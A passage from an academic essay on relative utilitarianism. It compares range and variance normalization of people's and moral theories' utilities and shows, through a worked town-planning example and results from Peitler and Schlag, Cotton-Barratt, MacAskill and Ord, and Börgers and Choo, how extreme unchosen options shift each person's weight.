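The tie doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Peitler and Schlag call an option polar if it is the best on the menu for one person and the worst for everyone else, as each bliss state is here. They show that under their axioms, a planner whose menu contains only polar options must be indifferent among them. Exchanging two people's preferences in such a menu has the same effect as exchanging the labels of their two polar options, so a planner who treats people and options impartially has no grounds for favouring either option. Peitler and Schlag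 then add the ordinary options. Because these lie inside everyone's range, their axioms imply that the planner must stay indifferent among the polar options, which is possible only if each person's normalized utility has the same weight.

Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, derives similar weights in a similar way for the problem of how a society should divide what it owns. Each person's weight is the inverse of the most utility she could get from society's endowment. The key axiom, as the title suggests, is roughly that giving the whole endowment to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. If getting everything would be worth 1,000 to Ana and 20 to Cy, and getting nothing is worth 0 to both, their weights are 1/1,000 and 1/20, as in the bliss example. As a society becomes richer, the weight of someone who could enjoy ever more wealth falls, while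 the weight of someone whose wants are soon satisfied stays the same.

Keeping people's weights from before the bliss states came up would not obviously be better. At weights of 0.1 each, Ana's and Ben's bliss would score 100 apiece and Cy's would score 2, so Cy would never get a turn unless the others' bliss was unavailable. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives a more drastic example from moral uncertainty. A person has 99.9999% confidence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Saving a life seems like the natural common unit, but if she assumes that both views value it equally, the second view determines what she should do in nearly every case where lying could save someone, even billions of people. People with the largest extremes get to decide if the unit is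 set by ordinary stakes, but they lose their say in ordinary decisions if it is set by the extremes.

An option that nobody would choose can also decide between the bliss states. Adding the torture state back, at −990 for Ana and Ben and −10 for Cy, breaks the tie, and Cy's bliss wins with a total of about 1.995, against 1.831 for Ana's or Ben's. Cy's range now runs from −10 to 20, and the gap between Cy's bliss and a world that Cy values at 0 is two-thirds of that range. For Ana and Ben, the corresponding gap is only just over half of their range. Cy's bliss for certain now also beats the lottery that gives everyone a chance.

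### Bliss that is out of reach

Now suppose that the bliss states are impossible, but the town still includes them in the normalizing set because it thinks they show what each person could ideally have. The menu is the library, the stadium and the car park. Their totals are in the last table, and the stadium wins by 0.508 to 0.02. The gap of 0.488 is the same as in the first torture case because the ranges are the same length.

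Ana and Ben lose influence over the library when bliss is available, but they may get something far better. If no one can give them bliss, they lose the library because of how much they would have enjoyed bliss. The lottery argument cannot justify the second result, because no lottery can be held.

An unavailable best option can also set the weights in more realistic cases, and some people welcome the effect. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist that sells students and adults a good that costs nothing to produce. A policymaker must decide whether to let the firm charge the two groups different prices. If it can, students pay $20 and adults pay $35; otherwise, everyone pays $30. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

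| Price | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Students' normalized utility | Adults' normalized utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Free | $40,000 | $245,000 | 1 | 1 |

Measured in money, the single price is better, at $82,500 against $71,250 for separate prices. But Peitler and Schlag normalize utilities over every price from zero upwards. On that scale, the single price lowers each student's utility by 0.19 of their range and raises each adult's by 0.08, so separate prices win if the groups are equally large. A dollar of surplus for the adults counts for about a sixth as much as a dollar for the students because the set includes a price of zero, which the firm would never charge. If the set contained only the two pricing policies, each group would give a full point to the one it preferred,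 and the two would tie.

Peitler and Schlag regard the lower weight on the adults' surplus as making up for a missing transfer. The adults gain enough from the single price to compensate the students, but in practice they don't pay. One can accept this and still object to what happens to Ana and Ben. The free good measures how much of a product each group could enjoy, and the policymaker is setting that product's price, whereas the bliss states have nothing to do with what the town might put on an empty plot. Peitler and Schlag's theorem covers both sets of options without distinguishing between them.

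### Whose preferences gain weight

When extreme options enter the normalizing set, the people who gain influence over ordinary matters are those who would gamble with the extremes for the sake of ordinary things. Such people may be callous, contented or zealous. Cy as first described is safe from the torturers and not much troubled by what happens to Ana and Ben. Another Cy might have modest wants, so that a good stadium comes halfway to the best life imaginable. A third might face the same torture as everyone else but want the stadium enough to risk torture at even odds. Range normalization gives all three the same weight because the ordinary options take up half of each person's range.

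People lose influence when almost everything that matters to them lies outside the ordinary choice. This includes cautious people and people with large hopes, and altruists can lose the most. Suppose Ana minds the torture of a stranger one hundredth as much as her own, and minds each additional victim equally. A world in which someone tortures all eight billion living people is then about eighty million times as bad for her as one in which she is the only victim. An egoist with the same fear of torture and the same fondness for libraries minds the two worlds equally. If the world where everyone is tortured is in the normalizing set, the egoist has about eighty million times Ana's influence over the library.

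Moral theories that resemble Cy gain in the same way. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that classes nearly all actions as either forbidden or permitted, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. After range normalization, a lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the murderer the truth. The three philosophers add that this would hold even if her confidence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

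Their figure is easy to check. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian range is twenty billion lives, and saving a family of four is worth one five-billionth of it. A credence of 0.000001% is one in a hundred million, so the expected loss from the lie is still about fifty times the expected gain. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats this as sufficient reason to reject range normalization. The case has the same structure as the torture example, with utilitarianism in Ana's place and absolutism in Cy's.

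In the kindergarten case, however, the extreme options provided useful information. Once the normalizing set included an option for each of the other four children's deaths, the fifth child's cure outweighed those four children's extra toys. The added options showed how little a toy matters to a child compared with staying alive.

But the case depends on the set including a death for every child. If the set omits the one option in which the fourth child dies, that child's range is only the difference between 1,001 toys and 1,000, so the extra toy counts for a full point. The cure counts for at most a full point, and the other three children's extra toys add a tiny amount to the total for the toys. Omitting one hypothetical death therefore makes the toys win narrowly, and the fifth child dies. Extremes helped in the original case because they lengthened all the healthy children's ranges alike,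 as in the version of the torture example where Cy suffers with the others.

One torture state cut Ana's weight to a hundredth, and adding a thousand equally bad ones would not change it. Under variance normalization, her weight would also depend on how many such states there are.

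## Variance normalization: how common the extreme options are taken to be

Variance normalization uses all the options, not just each person's best and worst. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively recommends it over every other rule of this kind. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mostly discuss moral theories, but they intend the result to apply to people's preferences too.

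They start from two patterns of value. In a Bipolar pattern, the options cluster at two levels, as when a theory forbids some acts, permits the rest and makes few other distinctions. In an Outlier pattern, most options are about equally good, and a few are extremely good or extremely bad. Suppose there are a hundred options with equal shares. A Bipolar theory might value 50 of them at 0 and 50 at 1, while an Outlier theory values one at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at close to 0.5. Range normalization gives both theories the same range, so the Outlier theory has almost no influence unless a choice includes one of its two extreme options. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the Bipolar theory and about 0.07 for the Outlier theory, so variance normalization makes the Outlier theory's range about seven times as long as the Bipolar theory's.

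Sophie has 1% confidence in an absolutist ban on lying, which is a Bipolar theory, and 99% in a bounded utilitarianism, which is an Outlier theory. Variance normalization helps the utilitarian side, but whether it helps enough depends on numbers that the example leaves open. On a theory with only two levels, the gap between a forbidden act and a permitted one is at least two standard deviations, so at 1% confidence the lie has an expected loss of at least 0.02. If σ is the standard deviation of utilitarian value, counted in lives, then saving a family of four has an expected benefit of 0.99 × 4/σ, which exceeds 0.02 only if σ is below 198 lives. Options with ten billion lives at stake would alone push σ above 198 if their combined share exceeded about four in ten quadrillion, so variance normalization can favor lying to the murderer only if such options are almost absent from the calculation.

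Two other rules appeared in the literature before variance normalization. Amartya Sen mentioned one that in effect equalizes the distance between each person's mean and minimum utility, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned one that equalizes the distance between mean and maximum. Neither recommended his rule, but used it to show that the zero-one rule was an arbitrary choice among many. Both rules fail a simple symmetry test. Once the torture state is on the list, most of Ana's options lie near the top of her range, with one far below. If we reverse her preferences, most lie near the bottom, with one far above. A neutral rule should presumably give the two patterns the same weight. Sepielli's rule gives more weight to the first and Sen's gives more to the second, while range and variance normalization weight them equally.

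### Influence as distance from indifference

To answer the charge of arbitrariness, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord appeal to a principle of equal say, that theories held with equal confidence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. They show how this can fail by comparing total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean. If the two theories share a unit in worlds with only one person, total utilitarianism settles nearly every question about population size in a world of billions, even for someone far more confident in average utilitarianism. If they instead share a unit in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism settles nearly all of these questions.

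"Equal influence" still needs a definition. A person who is indifferent among all the options has no effect on the ranking, so one could measure anyone's influence by how far her utilities are from complete indifference. Ana's utilities for the library, the stadium and the car park make up a point in three-dimensional space, (10, 4, 0). The points with three equal coordinates form a line, and every point on that line represents indifference. The nearest one to Ana's is at her mean, (4.67, 4.67, 4.67), and the straight-line distance to it is

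√(5.33² + 0.67² + 4.67²) ≈ 7.12,

which is √3 times her standard deviation of 4.11. With n options, the distance is always √n times the standard deviation. Since n is the same for everyone, equal distances mean equal variances.

Other definitions of distance lead to other rules. If distance is the sum of the differences along the three coordinates, the nearest point of indifference is at Ana's median, 4, and the distance is 6 + 0 + 4 = 10. Making this distance equal for everyone gives them the same mean absolute deviation around the median, the average gap between an option and the person's median option. If distance is the largest single difference, the nearest point is halfway between her best and worst options, at 5, and the distance is 5, half her range. The same argument then supports range normalization.

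The three philosophers accept that the straight-line (Euclidean) distance is not obviously the right one. It belongs to an infinite family of distances, with the sum of the differences at one end and the largest difference at the other. Only the Euclidean distance treats every direction in the space alike, which is a mathematical reason to prefer it more than an ethical one.

Some independent support comes from voting theory. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) looked for a natural way to measure how far apart two people's preferences are. They required the distance to stay the same when the options are relabeled. They also required that if Alice's preferences gradually shifted to match Betty's by the shortest path, Alice would never change her mind about any comparison of lotteries on which the two already agreed. With at least four options, only one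 smooth (Riemannian) metric meets both conditions, apart from the choice of unit. It measures distances along a sphere on which everyone's utilities have a mean of 0 and the same variance.

This helps the equal-say argument only a little. Durand and colleagues consider only Riemannian metrics, so they leave out some of the competing distances. They also have to exclude the point of complete indifference, which is the starting point for every measurement in the equal-say argument. With three options, as on the town's plot, a metric built from range-normalized utilities also passes their tests. Durand and colleagues also warn explicitly against using positions on the sphere to compare one person's gains with another's.

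### Influence as voting power

Voting theorists define a voter's power as the probability that her vote changes the result when every way the others could vote is equally likely. Suppose we give Ana's preferences a little extra weight. This raises the library's total relative to the car park's in proportion to 10, the difference between them on her scale, and raises the stadium's relative to the car park's in proportion to 4. The first change overturns two and a half times as many narrow leads as the second. The chance that the extra weight decides the result is therefore proportional to the mean absolute difference between two options, and giving everyone the same chance would require equalizing that mean across people.

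But deciding between the library and the car park is also worth more to Ana than deciding between the stadium and the car park. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think influence should reflect this, so they multiply the chance of being decisive by the gain from it. The chance and the gain are both proportional to the difference in utility between the two options, so their product is proportional to its square. The average squared difference between two options drawn at random is twice the variance, so giving people equal influence in this sense means giving their utilities equal variance, which is variance normalization.

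In this argument, the normalized scale used to make the decision also measures each person's gain. Doubling Ana's numbers doubles both her chance and her gain, so their product quadruples. Only one scale therefore gives her the same product as everyone else, which makes the answer unique. But uniqueness doesn't show that equal gains on this scale are equally valuable to the people who receive them.

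The proof also treats the options symmetrically, assuming that each is equally likely to be in the lead before Ana's extra weight is added. This is false for the torture state, an extreme option that all three people rank last. But if that state has the same share as each ordinary option, comparisons involving it make up over 99.99% of Ana's measured influence. Most of her equal say is then the power to prevent something that nobody would have chosen, which leaves her less power over the library.

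Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects to equal say itself. He imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what we owe the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that is based on the film *The Big Lebowski* and advises everyone to take it easy. Intuitively, she should put far more of her time and money into helping the poor than into bowling, because so much more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalization removes that difference. With a fixed unit, Singer's view can still have more at stake in a decision about famine relief than in one about a free afternoon, but it can't have more at stake overall than Dudeism.

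Equal say is easier to defend for people than for theories. One can be unfair to a person, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge, but not to a theory, and we might want to stop someone with enormous desires from deciding everything. But Baker's objection has a counterpart here, because someone with mild tastes and someone in desperate need get the same variance, even if we are sure that the options matter far more to one of them.

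### How rare an extreme has to be

Suppose the ordinary options have a standard deviation of σ₀ for some person. An extreme option now enters with a share p of the total measure, at a distance E from the mean of the ordinary ones. The overall mean moves by pE towards the extreme, and the variance becomes

(1 − p)σ₀² + p(1 − p)E².

The second term is larger than the first when pE² exceeds σ₀², that is, when E exceeds σ₀/√p. So even if an extreme option's share is only one in a million, the second term is larger when that option is more than a thousand standard deviations away.

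In the first torture example, the library, the stadium, the car park and the torture state are worth 10, 4, 0 and −990 to Ana and Ben, and 0, 10, 5 and −10 to Cy. If the three ordinary options equally share the measure not given to the torture state, Ana's and Ben's utilities across those three options have a variance of about 16.89, and the torture state lies about 995 below their mean. For Cy, the variance is about 16.67, and the torture state lies 15 below the mean. These variances and distances are original calculations from the definitions, not findings from the literature.

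Just as with ranges, the library and the stadium tie when Ana's standard deviation is 1.2 times Cy's, which means when her variance is 1.44 times Cy's:

16.89 + 989,362p = 1.44 × (16.67 + 225p).

The solution is p ≈ 0.0000072, so the stadium wins once the torture state's share passes about 7 in a million. One such state among 100,000 equally weighted options would be enough.

Under mean absolute deviation around the median, the corresponding equation is

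3.33(1 − p) + 994p = 1.2 × [3.33(1 − p) + 15p],

and the stadium wins once p passes about 7 in 10,000. The threshold for the mean absolute difference is a little lower, at about 4.5 in 10,000. Range normalization has no threshold at all. It makes the stadium win as soon as the torture state is in the normalizing set, whatever its share.

The table gives Cy's weight relative to Ana's. The library loses whenever the figure is above 1.2.

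| Share of the torture state | Variance | Mean absolute deviation around the median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not included | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.63 | 1.03 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.72 | 1.29 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 22.9 | 3.84 | 50 |
| 1 in 4 | 58.2 | 40.2 | 50 |

Variance normalization lowers Ana's and Ben's weights much less than range normalization does when the torture state is rare, but slightly more when it is as common as each of the other options. The same pattern appears with the private bliss states from the previous section. If they are out of reach but each still has a share in the measure, the stadium again wins once that share passes about 7 in a million.

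Under variance normalization, an extreme option's effect depends on pE², so an option ten times as extreme has the same effect if it is a hundred times as rare. Under mean absolute deviation, the effect depends on pE, so the option only has to be ten times as rare. Switching between these two measures of distance from indifference changes the town's threshold by a factor of almost a hundred.

Even under mean absolute deviation, the less sensitive rule, people with ordinary fears may lose out. If Ana and Ben would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of torture to get the library instead of the car park, the torture state is about ten million units below their mean. The stadium then wins once the torture state's share passes about 7 in 100 trillion under variance normalization, or 7 in 100 million under mean absolute deviation.

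Shares this small are hard to estimate. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, recommends variance for problems with too many options to list, because it can be estimated from a sample. But if the torture state has a share of 1 in 100,000 and the town samples 10,000 options, the sample misses it about nine times out of ten, and the library wins. If the sample includes it once, its share appears to be 1 in 10,000, and Cy's relative weight is 2.6 instead of 1.27.

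### When there is no worst or best option

Total utilitarianism sets no limit on how good or bad a world can be, since you can always add another happy or miserable person. Range normalization cannot handle such a theory unless the options themselves are limited. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) see an advantage in variance normalization because it can handle many unbounded theories, provided that values become rare fast enough as they get more extreme.

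Suppose there is a torture state ten times as bad as the first, another ten times as bad as that, and so on without end. The variance is finite only if the shares eventually shrink by a factor of more than 100 at each step, on average. If the factor is exactly 100, every step adds about the same amount to the variance, so the total is infinite. For the mean absolute deviation to be finite, the factor must be more than 10.

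A measure that gives one theory a finite variance may give another an infinite one. The blog post mentions an "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average wellbeing by two to the power of the population. Suppose average wellbeing is the same everywhere and the share of worlds with N people halves with each extra person. On total utilitarianism, a world's value is then proportional to N, and the variance is finite. On the exponential theory, the value doubles each time the share halves, so even the mean is infinite. If we added up the theories' unnormalized values, the exponential theory would overwhelm the others in large populations, but dividing by its infinite standard deviation would give it no weight. If two theories have infinite variance, the formula doesn't define their relative weights.

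### Duplicates and middling options

All the thresholds above depend on the shares. The obvious default is to give every option an equal share, but then the result depends on how finely the options are divided. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options, worth 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another. Both theories have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two with no morally relevant difference between them, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence relative to the first.

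The same thing can change what the town builds, even without a torture state. Suppose the list has three car park designs, which differ only in ways that nobody cares about, and everyone prefers the stadium to all three. Each of the five entries has a share of one fifth. Ana's and Ben's variance falls from 16.9 to 15.4, but Cy's falls from 16.7 to 10, because the car park is exactly average for Cy. Cy's weight therefore rises more than theirs, and the stadium beats the library by about 0.1.

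Under range normalization, adding an option can never raise anyone's weight, and adding options inside everyone's range changes nothing. Variance normalization has neither property. Adding an option less than about one standard deviation from a person's mean lowers her variance and raises her weight, and adding one further away does the opposite. The thousand playgrounds, which didn't change anyone's weight under range normalization, would account for nearly all of the measure, and each person's unit would depend on how far the other options' utilities are from a playground's.

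MacAskill and colleagues reply that duplicates cause no problem if a measure gives each option a size. They compare the space of possibilities to a flat shape, with each option as a region. Cutting a region in two doesn't change its total area. If the car park had one third of the total measure, its three designs split that third between them, and every variance stays the same.

This works when someone divides an existing option, but it doesn't settle what share a new one should have. Suppose the two extra entries are a taxi rank and a bus depot, which all three people value exactly as much as a car park. If each gets the same share as the library, the stadium wins, as it did with the three car park designs. If they count as versions of "somewhere to put vehicles" and split a one-third share with the car park, the library wins. People's preferences don't determine which description is correct.

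*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a related problem, which its author calls "a big worry". An option can be a plan for what to do in various circumstances, and plans can depend on details that nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Suppose a grant application is equally likely to succeed or fail. If it succeeds, the town chooses between two designs, and only Ana cares which. If it fails, the town chooses between two others, and only Cy cares which. Each values their preferred design at 1 and the other at 0. If every plan gets an equal share, Ana's and Cy's utilities each have a standard deviation of 0.25.

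Now suppose a letter of acceptance is equally likely to be in blue or black ink, and plans can specify a different design for each colour. Half the plans then give Ana her preferred design for one colour but not the other. These plans lie at her mean, so her standard deviation falls to about 0.18 and her weight rises by about 41%. Cy's weight stays the same. The ranges don't change, and the post concludes that range normalization, though crude, has every desirable formal property that any of the rules can have. Giving no share to plans that depend on the ink would also avoid the problem, but that requires deciding in advance which details are irrelevant.

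### A prior as the measure

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord base an option's share of the measure on how likely the decision-maker is to face it. They average over all the choices she might have to make, whereas MacAskill and colleagues lean towards a separate calculation for each menu. The probabilities come from her fundamental prior, meaning those she would assign before taking any evidence into account. Her current beliefs change as she learns and acts, so if they were used, the relative weights would change too, and she might choose one option knowing that she would later wish she had chosen another.

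This keeps the measure fixed, but it also means that experience can't correct it. Ana may have excellent evidence that towns never have to choose whether to create torture states, but that evidence doesn't affect her prior. Philosophers also disagree about what settles such a prior. On a subjective view it is simply a fact about someone's psychology, while on an objective view it ought to meet certain standards. The three philosophers don't take sides. Whether the torture state's share is 5 in a million or 10 in a million can decide between the library and the stadium, and neither view obviously settles which share is right.

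The comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describe a different measure, in which each option's share is the probability that it is the favourite of a theory picked at random. In the town, the library gets a share of two thirds and the stadium one third. The torture state is nobody's favourite, so it has no effect, however bad it is. But if the normalizing set includes private bliss states, each is somebody's favourite, and together they get the whole measure. Cy's weight is then 50 times Ana's, the same as under range normalization.

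A further problem is that different people may have different priors. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that this is an old problem that variance normalization does not create. If people disagree about probabilities, no social ranking can both respect their unanimous preferences and be coherent itself. Anyone who adds up different people's preferences therefore already has to assume a single set of probabilities.

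The reply shows that the town needs common probabilities to compare risky prospects, but it doesn't make the choice of those probabilities harmless. With fixed weights, the town can compare a library with a stadium, neither of which carries any risk of torture, without considering how likely torture is. Under variance normalization, it has to assign the torture state a share even for that comparison. Ana and Ben do better if the share is small, and Cy does better if it is large. At a share of 1 in 1,000, one person with Cy's tastes has as much influence as nearly eight with Ana's.

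## Which axioms lead to relative utilitarianism, and what they leave unprotected

Under both range and variance normalization, options that nobody will choose can affect the ranking of the others. No rule avoids this altogether if the planner knows only people's preferences and accepts a few mild conditions. She can still limit which options have this effect, and trying to limit them as far as possible leads to relative utilitarianism.

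### Why some dependence is unavoidable

Peitler and Schlag consider a planner who uses people's vNM preferences to rank the options on a menu and all lotteries over them. They keep Harsanyi's requirements that the planner's ranking satisfy the vNM conditions, which they call rationality, and the strong Pareto condition. They add anonymity, which requires the planner's ranking to stay the same if people swap preferences.

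Arrow's work conflates the other two requirements. The independence condition rules out any effect from people changing their minds about options that are not on the menu, and menu independence rules out any effect from removing an option. Peitler and Schlag show that no rule satisfies all five requirements.

*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example that helps show where the conflict lies. Ana values x at 1 and y at 0, Ben values y at 1 and x at 0, and both value a compromise z at α, between 0 and 1. Suppose the planner finds x and y equally good, since the case is symmetrical. By rationality, she is then indifferent between x and a coin toss between x and y, which is worth 0.5 to each person. If α is 0.9, both people prefer z to the coin toss, so by strong Pareto the planner does too, and she ranks z above x. If α is 0.1, both prefer the coin toss, and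 she ranks z below x.

But Ana prefers x to z and Ben prefers z to x whatever α is. If only x and z are on the menu, their preferences are the same when α is 0.1 as when it is 0.9, so by the independence condition the planner must rank the two options the same way in both cases. By menu independence, she must keep that ranking when y is added, which contradicts the reversal we have just seen.

The general result holds without the assumption that x and y tie. As Börgers and Choo report, Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when everyone has vNM preferences.

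The planner can avoid the conflict by giving up either requirement. Without menu independence, she can rank x and z equally when they are the only options and let their ranking depend on α when y is also available. Without the independence condition, she can let the ranking depend on α in both cases, using people's opinions of y even when y is unavailable. Either way, y affects how she ranks x against z. A planner who could measure wellbeing directly in a common unit would not need y, but she would be using information beyond preferences.

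### The two theorems

Peitler and Schlag weaken one requirement at a time and try to keep as much of it as they can. They do this by restricting it to comparable options, which are those inside everyone's range:

min uᵢ ≤ uᵢ(a) ≤ max uᵢ for every person i,

where a is the option in question and the minimum and maximum run over the other options.

Their first theorem weakens menu independence. Removing an option must leave the ranking of the rest unchanged only if the option is comparable to those that remain. The only rule that satisfies this and the other four conditions is to range-normalize everyone's utilities over the menu and add them up.

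Their second theorem keeps full menu independence and weakens the independence condition. A change in people's preferences about an unavailable option can now affect the ranking, unless that option is comparable to the other possible options both before and after the change. Again, only one rule satisfies the axioms, but this one range-normalizes over all possible options, including those not on the menu.

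| Condition | Normalizing over the menu | Normalizing over all possible options |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality, strong Pareto, anonymity | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Independence condition | Satisfied | Only for comparable options |
| Menu independence | Only for comparable options | Satisfied |

Each condition is necessary. Without anonymity, the planner could give people's normalized utilities any fixed positive weights. Without rationality, she could use Yves Sprumont's rule, which ranks options by the lowest normalized utility anyone gets from them.

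The theorems also hold only if there are enough possible options. With n people, 2n + 4 options are sufficient, and fewer than 2n + 1 are not. For the town's three people, ten are enough and six are too few. With so few options, every one might be somebody's best or worst. None would then be comparable to the others, so the weakened requirement would never apply. The planner could then, for example, give extra weight to people who like most of the available options without violating any of the conditions.

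### How the proof fixes the weights

By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner must maximize some weighted sum of utilities. Peitler and Schlag find the weights using polar options like the private bliss states, among which the planner had to be indifferent.

Proving that indifference takes some care, because anonymity justifies swapping people but not options. Suppose the planner finds Ana's polar option, a, at least as good as Ben's, b.

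1. Ana and Ben swap preferences. By anonymity, the planner still finds a at least as good as b, although a is now Ben's favourite and b is Ana's.
2. Add two copies, a′ and b′, which everyone finds exactly as good as a and b, and then take a and b off the menu. The copies are comparable, so these steps don't disturb the ranking, and the planner finds a′ at least as good as b′.
3. While a and b are off the menu, people can change their minds about them without affecting the planner. Let everyone come to find b as good as a′, and a as good as b′.
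4. Put a and b back and remove the copies. The planner now finds b at least as good as a.

But a is again Ana's favourite and b is Ben's, so these are the preferences we started with. The planner finds each option at least as good as the other, so she is indifferent between them.

As with the bliss states, adding comparable options doesn't change this indifference, so everyone's normalized utilities must have equal weight. The last step removes the polar options. If each of them is worth 10 to one person and 0 to the other two, they are comparable to the library, the stadium and the car park, so equal weights still represent the planner's ranking of the three buildings. If the town has no such polar options, the independence condition lets the proof proceed as if it did, because preferences about unavailable options don't affect the planner's ranking.

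The planner is initially indifferent because she lacks information. On a menu of polar options, each person has one favourite and finds the rest equally bad. She cannot tell from those preferences whether Ana has more at stake than Cy, so if she can consult nothing else, she has no reason to favour either. When the library and the stadium are added, she learns more about everyone's preferences, for instance that the stadium is worth 0.4 of Ana's range. But under weakened menu independence, she cannot use any of this to reconsider the polar options.

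Someone who prefers variance normalization can reject that step. Variance normalization over the menu, with equal shares, satisfies rationality, strong Pareto, anonymity and the independence condition. It violates only the weakened form of menu independence, as it did when two extra car park designs made the stadium win.

### Options outside the box

A picture helps show how far the protection extends. Brandl represents each option as a point whose coordinates are people's utilities. The lotteries fill the space between the points and form a solid shape. The smallest box around this shape has one side for each person, running from her worst option to her best. The comparable options are the ones inside the box.

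The theorems protect the ranking against any number of added options, as long as each one lies inside the box, which means within every person's range. The waste depot lay within Ben's and Cy's ranges but below Ana's, so neither theorem protects the library against it. The torture state and the private bliss states lie far outside the box. The theorems don't protect the ranking against these or any other extreme option, because each is a new best or worst for at least one person.

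The planner can't simply add the missing protection, because the theorems allow only one rule. Suppose the torture state joins the menu, at −990 for Ana and Ben and −10 for Cy, and she wants to keep everyone's weight at 0.1. In one polar option in the new box, Ana gets 10 while Ben and Cy get their worst, −990 and −10. In another, Cy gets 10 while Ana and Ben both get −990. With weights of 0.1, the first option's total is −99 and the second's is −197, so she prefers the first.

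Most people would share her preference, but Peitler and Schlag's conditions require her to be indifferent between 1,000 units for Ana and 20 for Cy. To keep her preference, she must either violate one of the conditions that make her indifferent when the menu has only polar options, or let ordinary options like the library affect how she ranks the polar ones. The second approach protects ordinary choices from extreme options, but gives up some of the protection against ordinary options.

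The theorems do not apply if there is no worst option. When Peitler and Schlag extend them to infinitely many possible options, they consider only preferences for which each person has a best and a worst. If there were a worse state for every torture state, there would be no worst option to assign a utility of 0 when normalizing.

### Redundant options and other derivations

Dhillon and Mertens had derived relative utilitarianism 25 years earlier from a weaker independence condition, which covers only redundant options. An option is redundant if a single lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. A redundant option therefore lies inside the solid shape, whereas a comparable option can lie anywhere in the box.

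| Added option | Ana | Ben | Cy | Redundant? | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavilion | 4.67 | 5 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Playground | 4 | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Depot | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Everyone finds the pavilion exactly as good as an equal chance of the library, the stadium and the car park. No lottery over those three matches the playground for everyone, because the playground's three utilities add up to 12, while those of any such lottery add up to between 14 and 16.

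Brandl justifies ignoring redundant options on the grounds that people's utilities should be traded off in the same way whenever the achievable utilities are the same. This is hard to object to, but it is a much weaker condition, and Peitler and Schlag show that it would not be enough for their theorems. They adapt a rule from Sprumont, which adds 1 to each person's normalized utility and finds the lottery that maximizes the product of these sums. Each person's sum at that lottery becomes the weight on her normalized utility. If Ana wants x and Ben wants y, the product is largest for a coin toss between them, both weights are 1.5, and x and y tie. Suppose a new option is worth 0.9 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. The product is now largest at that option, the weights become 1.9 and 1.5, and x beats y. The weaker condition permits this change because the new option, although inside both people's ranges,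 is not redundant.

Dhillon and Mertens exclude such rules with other axioms, which Börgers and Choo describe as a very weak monotonicity condition and an intricate continuity condition. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many other people share her preferences. Dhillon (1995) thought continuity had no clear ethical meaning. To avoid it, *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* proposes a Pareto condition for groups. If society is split into two groups, and each group's combined preferences rank one lottery at least as high as another, then society must too.

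Her first theorem was meant to show that under this condition each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, refuted the first part of the theorem as published in 1998, after Dhillon had confirmed that they were reading it as she intended. They also found that Dhillon and Mertens wrongly claim that monotonicity alone makes a person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences. An example two pages later in the same article disproves the claim.

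Börgers and Choo's own derivation starts from the planner's exchange rate between two people. If she lowers Ana's chance of getting her favourite option instead of her least favourite by one percentage point, by how much must she raise Ben's to compensate? Under relative utilitarianism, the answer is always one point. They obtain this from the Pareto condition and three others:

- Separability: the exchange rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. This rules out extra weight for someone because her views are unusual.
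- Invariance: suppose Ana ranks one option between two others, and everyone else is indifferent among all three. If Ana changes her mind about the middle option but still ranks it between the other two, the exchange rates stay the same. This rules out giving her less weight because she has bad taste.
- Anonymity: the planner treats people symmetrically.

The invariance condition determines what happens when an option becomes extreme, although it seems to concern only harmless middling options, and the middle option is always redundant. Suppose the depot has been on the list all along, and Ana at first finds it as bad as the car park. Her normalized utilities are 1 for the library, 0.4 for the stadium, and 0 for the car park and the depot. If she comes to dislike the depot more, so that it falls to −0.25 on her original scale, her normalized utilities become 1 for the library, 0.52 for the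 stadium, 0.2 for the car park and 0 for the depot.

We could equally say that the depot stayed where it was while the stadium and the car park became better. Ana's preferences are the same under either description. In the second, only options between the library and the depot have changed, so by invariance (with separability to handle other people's preferences) the planner must give Ana's whole range the same weight as before. The gap between the library and the car park is now a smaller part of that range, so it counts for less.

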